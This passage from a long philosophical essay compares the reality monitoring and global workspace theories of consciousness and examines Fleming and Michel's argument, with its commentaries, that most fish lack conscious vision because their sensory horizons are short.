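The bands partly support Birch's view that the distinction between first-order and higher-order theories isn't very useful. PRM shares a band with workspace theory and Lamme's recurrent processing theory, while another higher-order theory, Edmund Rolls's, is in the narrowest band because it requires language-like thought. But the two widest bands contain first-order theories, such as Merker's and Tye's, and no higher-order ones. So even if PRM included more animals than workspace theory, some first-order theories would probably include more than PRM.

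### Reconstructing the argument

The 2022 abstract doesn't set out an argument for the possibility, but we can reconstruct one:

1. A brain can mark a sensory signal as reliable and current without a concept of mind and without copying the signal's content.
2. Any animal that reuses its senses for memory or planning has a use for such marks.
3. Many animals reuse their senses in this way.
4. Global broadcasting requires one shared space that supplies many different consumers.
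5. An animal could have the marks but only a few consumers.
6. So the marks could be more widespread than global broadcasting.

Birch's abstract contains the conclusion and the part of the first premise about copying. Greely defends the part about concepts and goes further than the second premise, since he thinks such an animal couldn't survive long without reality testing. He was writing about metacognition, though, not broadcasting. The fourth premise follows Birch's description of the workspace. The third and fifth premises are additions that the argument needs.

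The second premise is weaker than it looks, because an animal can lack something that would be useful to it. For instance, partly separate channels for memory and perception might prevent most confusion between the two without any marks.

The third premise is also in tension with the fifth. Planning with the senses involves keeping an image active while other systems evaluate it and choose an action, which is what a workspace is supposed to do. If only animals with a workspace can plan this way, planning gives us no examples of monitoring without broadcasting. Simpler kinds of reuse might provide some. For example, a tone can evoke the taste of sugar in a rat through association alone, which doesn't seem to require a workspace. Random noise also makes it useful for a brain to check its signals, even if the animal never remembers or imagines anything.

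### Four possible relations

Humans presumably have both mechanisms, so the two groups of species overlap. Two invented animals help to show how they might differ.

The first is a newt that hunts worms by smell. When it returns to a place where it once found worms, its brain reactivates the smell, and a monitor marks the smell as remembered, so the newt doesn't bite the mud. When it smells a real worm, it forms a simple belief that a worm is there. This belief guides only its feeding, so the newt has monitoring without global broadcasting.

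The second is a perch whose brain broadcasts whatever it sees. The sight of a pike affects where the perch swims, what it remembers, whether it keeps feeding and where it looks next. But the perch has no reality monitor, and its brain treats any signal strong enough to enter the workspace as real. PRM implies that the newt is conscious and the perch isn't, and workspace theory implies the opposite.

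| Relation between the two groups | Are there animals like the newt? | Are there animals like the perch? | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring is wider | Yes | No | Every species that uses signals for many purposes also discounts internal ones, but some species do only the second |
| Broadcasting is wider | No | Yes | Every species that discounts internal signals also uses signals for many purposes, but some species do only the second |
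| The groups are the same | No | No | The two abilities always occur together |
| The groups partly overlap | Yes | Yes | Each ability occurs without the other in some species |

Reality monitoring could be more widespread than global broadcasting in two senses. It might occur in every species that broadcasts and in others too, or it might just occur in more species. Suppose that out of 1,000 species, 200 have both mechanisms, 500 only monitor, like the newt, and 100 only broadcast, like the perch. Then 700 species monitor reality and 300 broadcast, so monitoring is more widespread in the second sense. But a third of the species that broadcast don't monitor, so finding a workspace in an animal wouldn't show that PRM also counts it as conscious. A single species like the perch would disprove the first claim but not the second.

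The existing evidence doesn't show which relation holds, because researchers have mostly looked for the two mechanisms in different animals. Many of the experiments on mistaking memories for perceptions used rats and mice, while the best recordings of something like ignition come from monkeys and crows. To find out, researchers would have to test the same species for both. For example, they could check whether a rat that has learned to discount an evoked taste can use a real taste for several unrelated purposes.

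### Is the belief system already a workspace?

A newt with reality monitoring but no global broadcasting may be impossible. According to PRM, the monitor sends its output to what Michel calls a "general belief formation system". Such a system would take in signals from all the senses and produce beliefs that serve many purposes, which sounds a lot like a global workspace. If every such system is a workspace, every animal that meets PRM's requirements also has global broadcasting, so reality monitoring can't be more widespread.

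*The Edge of Sentience* strengthens this objection. Birch says that a group he worked with, assessing whether machines could be conscious, realised that Lau requires the monitor to belong to a rational agent with beliefs, desires and plans. The monitor's output also has to inform the agent's planning. Without these requirements, PRM seems to need only sensory processing and a second unit that classifies the results, which Birch says would be easier to build than a workspace. The 2022 abstract doesn't include the requirements about agency and planning, and a newt whose beliefs guide only its feeding might not meet them.

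A defender of the newt can reply that a belief system and a workspace distribute information differently. A workspace sends the content itself to many systems at once, whereas PRM's monitor sends the belief system only a pointer to that content. The workspace also sends content back to the systems that supplied it. Birch treats this feedback as the core of the workspace theory, but a belief system could presumably work without it.

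This reply shows that the two systems could differ, but the difference may be small in practice. Beliefs combine with desires, so even a simple belief can serve several purposes. An animal that believes there is water to its left will go left if it is thirsty and right if it is afraid of crocodiles. If this flexibility is enough for global broadcasting, the objection succeeds. If broadcasting also requires feedback, ignition and many consumers, an animal could have beliefs without global broadcasting.

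The answer also depends on what we mean by a belief. Birch mentions Dennett's "intentional stance", an undemanding view on which an animal has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. The newt could easily qualify, whatever happens inside its brain. On a stricter view, an animal must have concepts and be able to combine them in reasoning, and an animal that can do this probably has something like a workspace.

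The undemanding view supports the idea that PRM could include animals that workspace theory leaves out, but not animals that Tye's theory does. Tye requires perceptions to be available to affect beliefs and desires, but he doesn't require a monitor. A perception that PRM counts as conscious would normally meet his condition too. So the conventional wisdom seems right about these two theories, because PRM is unlikely to include any animal that Tye's theory leaves out if we use the same definition of belief for both.

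Greely reverses the usual order of belief and monitoring. Philosophers such as P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans held that a creature can think with concepts only if it can conceive of objects that exist independently of its mind. Greely argues that their accounts assume the creature can tell perception from memory or imagination. If he is right, every animal with beliefs made up of concepts has some form of reality monitoring, so a perch with a workspace but no monitor couldn't have such beliefs. But the argument doesn't show that the newt is possible, because showing that would require an animal with beliefs but no workspace.

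### Confidence and reality

Shea and Frith argue that a global workspace needs confidence ratings to work effectively. If they are right, any animal with an effective workspace also has these ratings, which threatens the view that reality monitoring is rarer than global broadcasting. They also accept that metacognition can happen without broadcasting, so confidence ratings could well be more widespread than workspaces.

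But a confidence rating is different from a mark of reality. A woman walking in fog may be unsure whether the shape ahead is a cow or a bush, although she is certainly seeing something. She may also be sure of the colour of her front door, which she is only remembering. If her brain relied on confidence alone, it would treat the remembered door as more likely to be in front of her than the shape. Dijkstra and her colleagues also found that people's confidence doesn't indicate which of their judgements came from imagination. So the perch could have confidence ratings and still lack what PRM requires.

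The two might nevertheless depend on the same mechanism. If people use the discriminator to judge their confidence, as Michel suggests, signals that never reach it shouldn't affect their confidence. He cites a 2014 study by Vlassova and colleagues in which healthy people's confidence didn't reflect sensory evidence they weren't conscious of. Michel would expect this result, but so would a workspace theorist, since unconscious evidence doesn't enter the workspace and so isn't available for judging confidence.

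If Michel is right and the ratings in every workspace come from a discriminator, monitoring is at least as widespread as effective workspaces. If the belief system that PRM requires is always a workspace, broadcasting is at least as widespread as monitoring. If both conditions hold, the same species have monitoring and broadcasting, so PRM and workspace theory would agree about which animals are conscious and disagree only about why.

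### The specificity problem

Each of these arguments depends on how much detail we include in our definitions of "belief", "broadcasting" and "monitoring". Scientists develop theories of consciousness mainly by studying humans, and other animals are unlikely to have exactly the same mechanisms. To apply a theory to another species, we have to decide which details of the human mechanism matter. Henry Shevlin calls this the specificity problem (*Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, 2021).

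Defined broadly, reality monitoring is any process that gives unreliable signals less influence on behaviour, and a great many nervous systems probably do this. Defined narrowly, it is a mechanism that distinguishes perception from memory, imagination and noise, refers to particular sensory states, and informs a rational agent's plans. Global broadcasting can also be defined broadly, as one signal reaching several systems, or narrowly, as a network with a sharp threshold sending content to systems for memory, evaluation, planning and report, and back to the senses.

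The choice of descriptions can decide the comparison before anyone studies an animal. Here are five invented animals, with two made-up measurements for each:

| Animal | Systems that receive the same signal | Kinds of internal signal the brain tells apart from perception |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 (noise) |
| B | 2 | 1 (noise) |
| C | 3 | 2 (noise and memory) |
| D | 5 | 2 (noise and memory) |
| E | 9 | 3 (noise, memory and imagination) |

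Suppose that a coarse description of broadcasting requires a signal to reach at least two systems, and a fine one requires at least five. A coarse description of monitoring requires the brain to recognise at least one kind of internal signal, and a fine one requires all three. The number of animals that qualify is then:

- coarse monitoring, fine broadcasting: 5 monitor and 2 broadcast
- fine monitoring, coarse broadcasting: 1 monitors and 4 broadcast
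- both coarse: 5 monitor and 4 broadcast
- both fine: 1 monitors and 2 broadcast

Someone could choose the first pair of descriptions to make monitoring seem more widespread, or the second to make broadcasting seem more widespread. Describing both mechanisms in equal detail seems fairer, but in this example the answer still changes between the last two pairs. The meaning of "equal detail" is also unclear, because there is no common scale for comparing a number of systems with a number of kinds of signal.

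The same problem affects real claims about broadcasting. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carruthers holds that a central mental workspace is strongly conserved across species, even though he denies that there are facts about which other animals are conscious. Birch argued in 2020 that a wide range of animals might share a core broadcast mechanism. If we define broadcasting by that core, it could be as widespread as monitoring or more so. So the possibility Birch raised in 2022 is easiest to defend if we define broadcasting more strictly than he did in 2020.

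Black suggests defining the workspace by capacities that humans and animals share. This would be a reasonable way to extend workspace theory to other species, but we would have to define reality monitoring by shared capacities too. Otherwise, we would distort the comparison by choosing a definition of broadcasting that animals fit and then counting how many fit it.

PRM has a problem with specificity, though it might seem a smaller one than workspace theory's, which is that the theory leaves open how global the broadcasting has to be. Birch compares a mark of reality to the tag on a checked bag, which is either attached or not, but we still have to decide what counts as a mark. An animal's brain might mark smells but not sights, or separate signals from noise but not from memories. PRM also requires a system that forms beliefs, and such systems probably vary across species as much as workspaces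 do.

Evidence from humans can rule out some of the most fine-grained descriptions. Birch notes that people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often vividly describe, once they recover, what they experienced in the meantime. A workspace therefore doesn't need speech as a consumer. Researchers could look for similar evidence about planning or other consumers, and about people who can no longer tell memory from imagination. But this method relies on patients remembering and reporting their experiences, so it can't show whether someone who had also lost those abilities would still be conscious.

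## Does reality monitoring exclude most fish?

Birch used perceptual reality monitoring (PRM) as his example of a higher-order theory that might cover a wide range of animals. Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel start from the same theory but conclude that most fish probably don't consciously see anything. Their article, *Sensory horizons and the functions of conscious vision*, appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in June 2026 with 34 commentaries and a response. Fleming worked with Dijkstra on the experiments in which people confused imagination with perception, and Michel wrote the step-by-step account of the discriminator, the mechanism that marks sensory signals as real.

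An animal's sensory horizon is the distance at which it can detect something new without moving. Fleming and Michel's argument has five premises:

1. Conscious vision is too slow to guide immediate reactions, but it is useful for planning.
2. An animal has time to plan only if it can see far enough ahead.
3. Most animals that live in water can't see that far.
4. Planning creates the need for reality monitoring.
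5. A visual state is conscious when a reality monitor selects it as a reliable reflection of the world now.

They infer that most aquatic animals had no need to evolve conscious vision and probably don't have it. In their view, conscious vision spread after vertebrates moved from water to land, about 400 million years ago.

### How slow is conscious vision?

Fleming and Michel estimate the speed of consciousness from postdiction, in which a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. For example, a shape that appears 70 milliseconds after a target can make the target invisible. If people were already conscious of the target when the shape appeared, it would be too late to hide it. So Fleming and Michel infer that becoming conscious of the target takes at least 70 milliseconds. Other effects work over longer delays:

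| Later event | What it changes | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle fills the gap between two aligned line segments | The segments look misaligned | 200 milliseconds |
| A magnetic pulse reaches the early visual cortex | How two shifted patterns blend into one | About 350 milliseconds |
| A cue draws attention to the place where a stimulus was | The stimulus becomes easier to identify and seems more visible | 400 milliseconds after the stimulus disappears |
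| A pattern shifted in the opposite direction appears in a moving stream | The two shifts cancel out | 450 milliseconds |

The last effect comes from a 2019 study by Leila Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues. They showed people a series of pairs of vertical bars, one bar above the other, that seemed to move across the screen. In the first pair, one bar was shifted slightly to the side. People saw the same shift in the later pairs, even though those bars were aligned, and could tell its direction 75% of the time. When a pair with the opposite shift appeared up to 450 milliseconds after the first, they did no better than chance. Telling them how the experiment worked and asking them to concentrate on the first pair didn't help.

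The brain seems to combine everything that falls within about 450 milliseconds of the start of the stream. A shift at 100 milliseconds doesn't cancel an opposite shift at 550, even though those two are also 450 milliseconds apart. Fleming and Michel think consciousness usually takes at least 350 milliseconds, and that the delay may vary with attention and with where in the visual field something appears.

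People can react much faster than this. They can start moving their eyes towards a picture of an animal in under 150 milliseconds, and towards a face in about 100. Fleming and Michel infer that unconscious vision guides these movements. A baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds, so if they are right, he becomes conscious of the ball leaving the pitcher's hand at about the time he has to hit it. They explain that he doesn't notice any delay because an experience can represent the swing and the ball's arrival as simultaneous even if the experience itself happens later.

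Several commentators reject this account of postdiction. Ian Phillips thinks that conscious vision could begin quickly with a partial version of the scene, which the brain then adds to and corrects. A person might be conscious of the first pair's shift for a moment, until the opposite shift arrives. Fleming and Michel had already called this kind of proposal ad hoc. Someone could equally say that people are briefly conscious of a masked target, which even many theorists who believe in unreportable experiences deny.

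They also cited a 1995 experiment by Cowan and Greenspahn. A target appeared on the left of a screen and, 100 milliseconds later, on the right, so that it seemed to move across. On half the trials it appeared twice on the left, which kept people from predicting the movement. Some people had to respond when the target seemed to pass the midpoint, and others when it reached the end. Nobody can see it pass the midpoint until it has appeared on the right, because the brain has no movement to fill in before then. If people first saw it on the right and only afterwards experienced the movement, they should have responded sooner to the end than to the midpoint, but the response times were the same.

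Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams reply in *On the speed of conscious perception* that some fast accounts also predict this result. On these accounts, the brain updates its whole estimate of the target's path as soon as new information arrives, so the midpoint and the end become available together. Phillips adds evidence that people can briefly use information about a masked target before losing it. In experiments by Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin, people distinguished displays with a target from those without one much better when they answered quickly than when they answered slowly. Fleming and Michel could attribute the quick answers to unconscious vision, but the dispute is partly about whether unconscious vision can do this much.

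Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that behaviour can't settle such cases. A person would say and do the same things whether her brain edited the information before she experienced it, or she had one experience and then another replaced it in memory. Turner and colleagues think this still holds. Postdiction measures how long the brain keeps combining information, which needn't be how long it takes for experience to begin. They expect brain recordings to be more useful. In one study, the brain took about 450 milliseconds to settle on whether a speech sound was a "b" or a "p", which makes slow awareness of speech more plausible. But people can repeat random syllables about 200 milliseconds after hearing them.

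In *Too slow to see?*, Arstila and Railo think that conscious vision can emerge after about 200 milliseconds and guide behaviour. They also think Fleming and Michel rely too heavily on rare effects. Ned Block distinguishes the formation of a percept, which could be fast, from a slower process that fixes it. He adds that formation may be too fast for a higher-order pointer to develop. If so, people would have conscious percepts before the discriminator had produced its output, and both PRM and the claim about speed would be false.

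The objections make the figure of 350 milliseconds much less secure than the experiments behind it. But the conclusion about fish depends less on that figure than the order of the argument suggests. De Jong, in *Conscious vision*, rejects the interpretation of postdiction but is still convinced that the move to land affected how conscious vision works over time. Someone could also drop the claim about speed and argue from PRM alone that if fish don't plan, and only planners need a reality monitor, fish have no use for one. If consciousness is fast, however, fish could use it to escape from predators, and there would be less reason to expect it only in animals that can see far.

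### How far can fish see?

Water scatters and absorbs light. A standard measure of this is the attenuation length, the distance over which a narrow beam loses 63% of its light. For bluish light, Fleming and Michel give up to 24 metres in clear ocean water, 2 to 7 metres in coastal or fresh water, and more than 25,000 metres in air. If *L* is the attenuation length, the share of light left after a distance *d* is e^(−*d*/*L*). After 20 metres, that leaves:

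- in fresh water with an attenuation length of 5 metres: e^(−4) = 2%
- in clear ocean water: e^(−0.83) = 43%
- in air: 99.9%

Fleming and Michel say that fish can see tens of metres at best and usually detect predators and other things that matter to them only one or two body lengths away. Moving onto land increased visual range about a hundredfold. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the space an animal could watch grew about a millionfold.

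A simple calculation shows how distance turns into time. Suppose a predator approaches at 3 metres a second, and compare a conscious percept that takes 0.45 seconds to form with one that takes 0.2:

| Distance when the prey detects the predator | Time until it arrives | Time left after 0.45 seconds | Time left after 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 0.17 seconds | None | None |
| 2 metres | 0.67 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 0.47 seconds |
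| 20 metres | 6.7 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| 200 metres | 67 seconds | 66 seconds | 66 seconds |

On either estimate, conscious vision comes too late when danger is detected half a metre away but leaves plenty of time at 20 metres. The dispute about speed therefore matters most for animals that detect danger a metre or two away.

In *Fish see further than you might think*, Colin Allen argues that the things that matter to fish lie beyond the range that the 450-millisecond delay rules out. He concludes that if reality monitoring is an important function of consciousness, it probably evolved well before vertebrates moved onto land. In the example, a fish has 450 milliseconds if it detects the predator from just 1.35 metres away. Many fish in clear water could plausibly do this, and for a large shark that distance is less than one body length. The premise that fish see only short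 distances is more convincing for a minnow in a muddy river. Allen had already warned, in *Fish Cognition and Consciousness*, against drawing hasty conclusions about such a diverse group.

Browning and Veit, in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, say that fish's other senses give them a much wider horizon than vision does. They mention hearing, electroreception, the detection of chemicals, and the lateral line, a row of organs that senses movement in the water. Their claim is plausible for hearing, because sound travels far in water, but less so for electroreception. Fleming and Michel use an electric fish as an example of an animal with a short sensory horizon.

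Cheng and Tseng, in *Multisensory horizon*, object to treating the senses separately. Goldfish, for example, startle more strongly when they see and hear something at once. This doesn't show that fish plan, since a startle is the kind of rapid reaction that Fleming and Michel consider unconscious. But a sound could warn a fish about a predator long before the fish sees it.

Fleming and Michel had already suggested that planning should increase with the combined range of an animal's senses. They could therefore accept that a fish with good hearing makes plans and consciously experiences sound, though this would make the move to land less important in the history of consciousness. In *The case of conscious olfaction*, Coppin agrees that the move may have changed vision more than other senses. She argues that smell in humans works largely without awareness, so it may often not need to be conscious.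 A fish might not need to be conscious of a scent to follow it for a long distance.

### Why would planning need a monitor?

Fleming and Michel use "planning" to mean using an internal model of the world to work out what would happen after different actions. An animal acting out of habit only repeats what has brought rewards before, so it may keep working for a food that has lost its appeal, while an animal that plans can adjust. Kim and Koh used this difference to rule out habit in their mice.

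Some evidence from people links this flexibility to consciousness. In one kind of experiment, a person sees a word such as "referee" and then has to complete "ref" with any other word. This is easy if she saw the word consciously. If it appeared too briefly for that, she uses it more often than chance, despite the instruction. The blindsight patient GY had a similar difficulty when asked to say "down" for a pattern in the upper part of his visual field and "up" for one in the lower part. In his blind field he tended to give the real location, and he made this mistake more often when higher contrast made the signal stronger.

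Planning also has to be useful enough to justify the effort. In a 2020 simulation by Mugan and MacIver, a prey animal on a grid tried to reach safety while a predator chased it. When prey could see far enough, those that planned survived more often than those that relied on habit, and the advantage was greatest with a moderate number of obstacles. Obstacles hide the prey and the predator from each other, so it helps to think about where each will go next. With the short visual range typical of water, prey had no time to plan.

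*The Introspective Agent* (2022) reports a similar result from simulated animals with adjustable senses and planning abilities. The researchers assumed that seeing a given distance takes more resources in water than on land, while planning takes the same amount in both. The best design planned far ahead when long-range vision took few resources, and hardly planned when it took many. The simulations make the link between sight and planning plausible, but they can't establish how far real fish see or whether they plan. They also measure only how well an animal behaves, so the results would be the same if planning were unconscious.

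Fleming and Michel think planning creates a need for reality monitoring because planning, like imagination, uses the same perceptual system as seeing. Recordings from rats suggest that the simulations involved in planning are very fast. Cells in the hippocampus can represent a series of places along a possible route in less than 200 milliseconds, and in one study they alternated between representing two upcoming paths, spending about 125 milliseconds on each.

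Fleming and Michel think most such simulations are unconscious because the monitor doesn't select them. It selects a stable picture of the world for the simulations to use. They note that people with aphantasia, who report no mental images, do well on tasks that seem to require them. Their account must still explain why some mental images are conscious. Lau explains this by adding marks such as "imagination", while Fleming and Michel propose that the monitor first marks a vivid image as real and other information then overrides this impression.

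Long-range vision creates another problem, which Fleming and Michel call Hamlet's problem in perception. A fish about to collide with a predator has to act on whatever information it has, but an animal watching a distant shape can keep looking and needs some way to decide when it has seen enough. A monitor could solve this by ending the search once a signal is reliable enough. In one experiment, people asked for a second look more often when they were less confident, even though their accuracy was the same. This supports a role for confidence in human perception, but Fleming and Michel accept that a brain could also stop gathering evidence without metacognition.

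### Do fish plan?

Fleming and Michel don't exclude every aquatic animal. They allow for several possible exceptions:

- Coral reefs and tide pools have the kind of clutter that rewards planning. Groupers hunt with moray eels and indicate where prey is hiding, and gobies that live in tide pools quickly learn the layout of the area, which lets them jump from one pool to another.
- Octopuses use elaborate deception against predators and rivals at intermediate distances.
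- Archerfish shoot jets of water at insects above the surface, so they benefit from seeing through air.
- Whales and dolphins descend from land mammals, and some use echolocation over long distances.

They consider conscious vision least likely in open-water fish, which live away from shores and reefs. Trout are hard to classify because fresh water limits how far they can see, but streams are often cluttered, and trout also catch insects at the surface.

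Browning and Veit think the argument concentrates too much on emergencies. Fish also move between feeding areas, look for shelter and deal with one another, and they can do all this slowly. Cleaner fish find parasites on other fish by sight, and have responded to marks on their own bodies seen in a mirror. Many sharks stalk or ambush their prey, and a shark lying in wait has time to assess what it sees even if its visual range is only a few metres. The time available to an animal therefore depends on what it is doing as well as on how far it sees. A short visual range is poor evidence that an animal never has time to plan, although having the time doesn't show that it does plan.

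*Thinking fast and slow* (2026) reports more than 5,000 underwater trials with two closely related species of cichlid in Lake Tanganyika. The species behaved identically when choices were simple and differed only when they became more complex. This shows that wild fish do more than react to the nearest stimulus. The evidence that they simulate outcomes is only suggestive, because a species could handle complex choices differently without doing so.

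Archerfish quickly turn towards the place where falling prey will land. *Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making* describes tests in which the fish turned accurately towards "virtual" landing points, even when the feeders were 11 or 22 centimetres from those points. They reacted as fast as they did to real landing points and made the same kind of turn. The fish were aiming at a predicted event, not at an object in view. If decisions this fast can use predictions, some behaviour that looks like planning may not need slow conscious vision.

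Jablonka and Englander conclude in *Conscious vision in fish*, from what is known about fish cognition and evolution, that most fish probably have conscious vision and that it evolved well before vertebrates lived mainly on land. Their approach is based on learning. In *Living and Experiencing*, Jablonka and Ginsburg connect the evolution of consciousness to unlimited associative learning, which is open-ended, uses representations and can generate new ones. An animal could learn this way without seeing far, so the two sides would still disagree about some fish even if they agreed about everything those fish do.

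One commentary presents model-based decisions in fish as a dilemma for Fleming and Michel. Presumably, the argument is that if fish plan and planning requires conscious vision, then conscious vision could evolve without long sight. If fish can plan without conscious vision, planning can't explain why land animals needed it. Fleming and Michel can reduce the problem by adding fish that plan to their exceptions, as they do with gobies and groupers, but the more fish they add, the less the move to land explains.

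Suddendorf and Redshaw, in *Peeking ahead in space and time*, point out that planning, reasoning about hidden objects and reality monitoring develop relatively late in children, and that not all land animals have these abilities. If Fleming and Michel meant them in a demanding sense, their hypothesis might exclude toddlers and many land animals as well as fish. Fleming and Michel say they mean something simpler, a fast and intuitive simulation that can happen without deliberate thought, but fish are more likely to meet that lower standard too.

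An older argument, from *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, is that human unconscious vision is too brief and inflexible for an animal to survive on it alone. The paper dates consciousness to more than 500 million years ago, long before vertebrates moved onto land. Its claim may be true of human unconscious vision, which normally works alongside conscious vision, but a fish that had never had conscious vision could have evolved better unconscious vision than ours. Fleming and Michel's case has the same weakness, because the fact that humans react quickly without consciousness doesn't show that fish do.

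### Jumping spiders

Jumping spiders hunt by sight over a distance. A commentary about them notes that their tactics suggest planning, and that they seem to use information acquired in one place when they act in another. Fleming and Michel's reasoning would then imply that the spiders depend on reality monitoring and have conscious vision. The commentary asks whether this follows, and whether we could know what kind of consciousness a spider has.

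The most impressive planners are spiders of the genus *Portia*, which specialise in eating other spiders. Cross and Jackson write in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* that *Portia* is good at choosing between two indirect routes when only one leads to prey it couldn't otherwise reach. Their own experiments tested whether *Portia africana* can also tell when it needs a detour. The spider could see a lure, either prey or a piece of leaf, at the start of a trial but not later. Water restricted where it could walk, and there was always an indirect path.

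Once the lure is out of sight, the spider can't walk towards what it sees, so its brain has to preserve information about the prey or the route. Whether this is planning in Fleming and Michel's sense is less clear. The spider could compare two routes by simulating a walk along each, or it could look along them at the start, notice which one is unbroken and follow it. The second method requires memory but might not require the visual system to produce images that the spider could mistake for the world.

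Spiders also show that distance in metres is a poor measure of how much time an animal has. A spider creeping towards a motionless victim on the other side of a small bush can take far longer than a tuna has to react to something several metres away. If Fleming and Michel accept that the spiders plan by simulation, they have to accept that the spiders are likely to have conscious vision. Their theory would then exclude most fish, which are vertebrates like us, while including animals with tiny brains whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago. This result isn't absurd under PRM, because the theory identifies consciousness by what a mechanism does, not by how closely an animal is related to humans.

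### Pain, touch and other senses

Even if most fish lack conscious vision, they might have other experiences. Fleming and Michel say that states such as pain, fear and touch aren't conscious if an animal uses them only for reflexes and habits. They leave open two possibilities for an animal with only short sensory horizons. It may have no conscious states, because all planning and reality monitoring depend on long horizons. Or it may see unconsciously but have other conscious states, like a blindsight patient who can consciously hear and feel pain.

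If the first possibility is right, a trout with an injured lip feels no pain, whereas under the second it could feel pain even if it consciously sees nothing. One reason to favour the second is that an animal might use information about its own body to plan, for instance to decide whether to keep feeding with a sore mouth, and this wouldn't require seeing anything far away. Fleming and Michel leave the question to future research on how pain and other feelings contribute to planning.

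Another commentary proposes that consciousness evolved to give things subjective value, so that animals would care about what they sense and act on it. If so, pain and pleasure are better clues to the origin of consciousness than distant vision, and a short visual horizon tells us little about whether an animal is conscious. In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig argue more broadly that a system could plan, monitor reality and decide when to stop gathering evidence without being conscious, in which case consciousness might do nothing. A defender of PRM would answer that in animals, being conscious consists in having the right monitor. But that answer assumes PRM, so evidence that an animal plans can't by itself persuade someone who rejects the theory that the animal is conscious.

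In their response, Fleming and Michel discuss how far their conclusions apply to other senses and to the behaviour of aquatic animals that use vision. They also clarify how they think postdiction, experience, reality monitoring and planning relate. They still hold that sensory horizons place "powerful constraints on theory" and lead to new testable predictions.

### Needing a monitor and having one

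If planning creates a need for a reality monitor, animals that plan probably have one, but animals that don't plan could still have one because something else might have made it useful. Michel's own account of the discriminator begins with neurons that fire by chance, which fish also have. Murky water makes it even harder to tell a faint predator from noise. One commentary argues that limited horizons could just as well make conscious perception more likely.

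Fleming and Michel could reply that a fish without plans or flexible beliefs can deal with noise by setting a threshold for each reflex. The fish flees if the signal from a dark shape is strong enough, and it doesn't need a mechanism that marks the shape as real for use in further thought. This reply fits PRM, which requires the monitor's output to reach a system that forms beliefs. But Tye and Allen-Hermanson disagree about whether fish have such a system, and how far fish can see doesn't settle the question.

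Reality monitoring might also work differently in fish. Fleming and Michel describe a monitor that gathers evidence and then selects a single interpretation as real. According to another commentary, when some mistakes do much more harm than others, a brain might do better to consider several interpretations at once or to accept a slightly wrong one quickly. A small fish loses a little energy if it flees from a shadow but could die if it ignores a pike. So a fast monitor could help an animal with a short horizon even if it raised many false alarms. Whether such a monitor would be enough for consciousness depends on how strictly we define reality monitoring.

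These disagreements about need explain why people who rely on the same mechanism reach such different conclusions about animals. Birch thought that reality monitoring could be more widespread than global broadcasting because it seems simple enough for many brains to have. Fleming and Michel ask which animals would have benefited from it and draw a boundary roughly between land and aquatic animals, with some aquatic exceptions. Lau, by Campbell's account, looks for brain circuits like ours and includes only a limited number of mammals. PRM doesn't specify which of these approaches to use. This makes it easier for a theorist to reach a convenient answer, a danger that Mazor sees across the whole field in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*.

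Some of Fleming and Michel's predictions would test the ecological claim more directly. They expect animals with longer sensory horizons to combine visual information over longer periods, so fish with short horizons shouldn't show postdictive effects that span 300 to 500 milliseconds. Researchers could train reef fish and open-water fish to discriminate patterns, then present a second pattern after various delays. If open-water fish showed long effects, they would be combining information for longer than the hypothesis allows. But short effects would show only that their vision settles quickly, which someone who thinks conscious vision is fast would also expect of a conscious fish.

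The hypothesis also predicts that only animals with long horizons and the ability to simulate events have reality monitors. Researchers could test this by adapting the taste-aversion experiments on rats and mice for open-water fish, using a coloured light to signal a particular food. If the fish formed the aversion after brief training but not after long training, as healthy rodents do, they might have learned to tell an evoked taste from a real one, though the same rival explanations would apply as in rodents. If the fish never formed the aversion, they might have an excellent monitor, or the light might never have evoked a taste for them to confuse with food.

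## How can consciousness in animals be estimated when theories disagree?

Testing open-water fish could show whether they have a reality monitor, but not whether having one makes an animal conscious. That depends on which theory is true, and the theories disagree. Birch describes three ways of studying animals in this situation:

- A theory-heavy approach takes a theory based on research on humans and applies it to other species, as Dennett and Rosenthal recommend.
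- A theory-neutral approach looks for similarities between humans and other animals in behaviour, function and anatomy, and infers consciousness by analogy. It leaves the choice of a theory until we know which animals are conscious.
- A theory-light approach, which Birch favours, assumes only that consciousness helps with some kinds of learning and thinking. He believes that all the popular theories can accept this.

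### The dilemma of demandingness

Birch rejects the theory-heavy approach because of what he calls the dilemma of demandingness. The best evidence about consciousness comes from people who can report what they experience. For global workspace theory, this evidence suggests that a complete human workspace is sufficient for consciousness. But no other animal has one, and an animal without one might still meet some other sufficient condition. To reach any conclusion about a crow, a theorist has to weaken the condition, for example by dropping the requirement of speech.

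Merker's theory requires only a working midbrain, but the evidence for it has to come from people who can't report their experiences. So the more animals a condition could apply to, the less reason we have to believe that it is sufficient for consciousness. It is also hard to show that a condition is necessary. Research on healthy adults doesn't show that a crow needs every part of the human global workspace, so a crow that lacks some parts might still be conscious.

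Berger and Mylopoulos think higher-order thought theory escapes the dilemma because the transitivity principle applies to every species. They acknowledge in *HOTT and heavy* that integrated information theory may also start from principles of this kind, but object that its requirements are typically so weak that even logic gates would be conscious. To show that many animals could meet the stricter requirements of higher-order thought theory, they suggest that some concepts are easier to acquire than others because they require fewer other concepts.

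If they are right, we can apply the theory to a bat without first making a description of the human brain less specific. We would still need to know whether the theory is true and whether bats have the thoughts it requires. This reply is harder to give for perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM). A monitor would be useful to any brain with noisy senses, but Lau's evidence that the monitor makes perceptions conscious comes mostly from human experiments, such as those on blindsight.

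The theory-neutral approach avoids the dilemma only if we can do without a theory, and Birch thinks we can't. His example is Newton's rule, which Tye applies unless there is a specific reason not to. Someone might say the lack of a cortex is such a reason. Tye answers by citing children with hydranencephaly, the same disputed evidence that Merker uses. Insects differ from us even more, since strictly speaking they don't have a midbrain either. To decide which of these differences matter, we need some account of the minimum that consciousness requires. Birch points out that this is more ambitious than a theory of what is sufficient in humans.

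### The facilitation hypothesis

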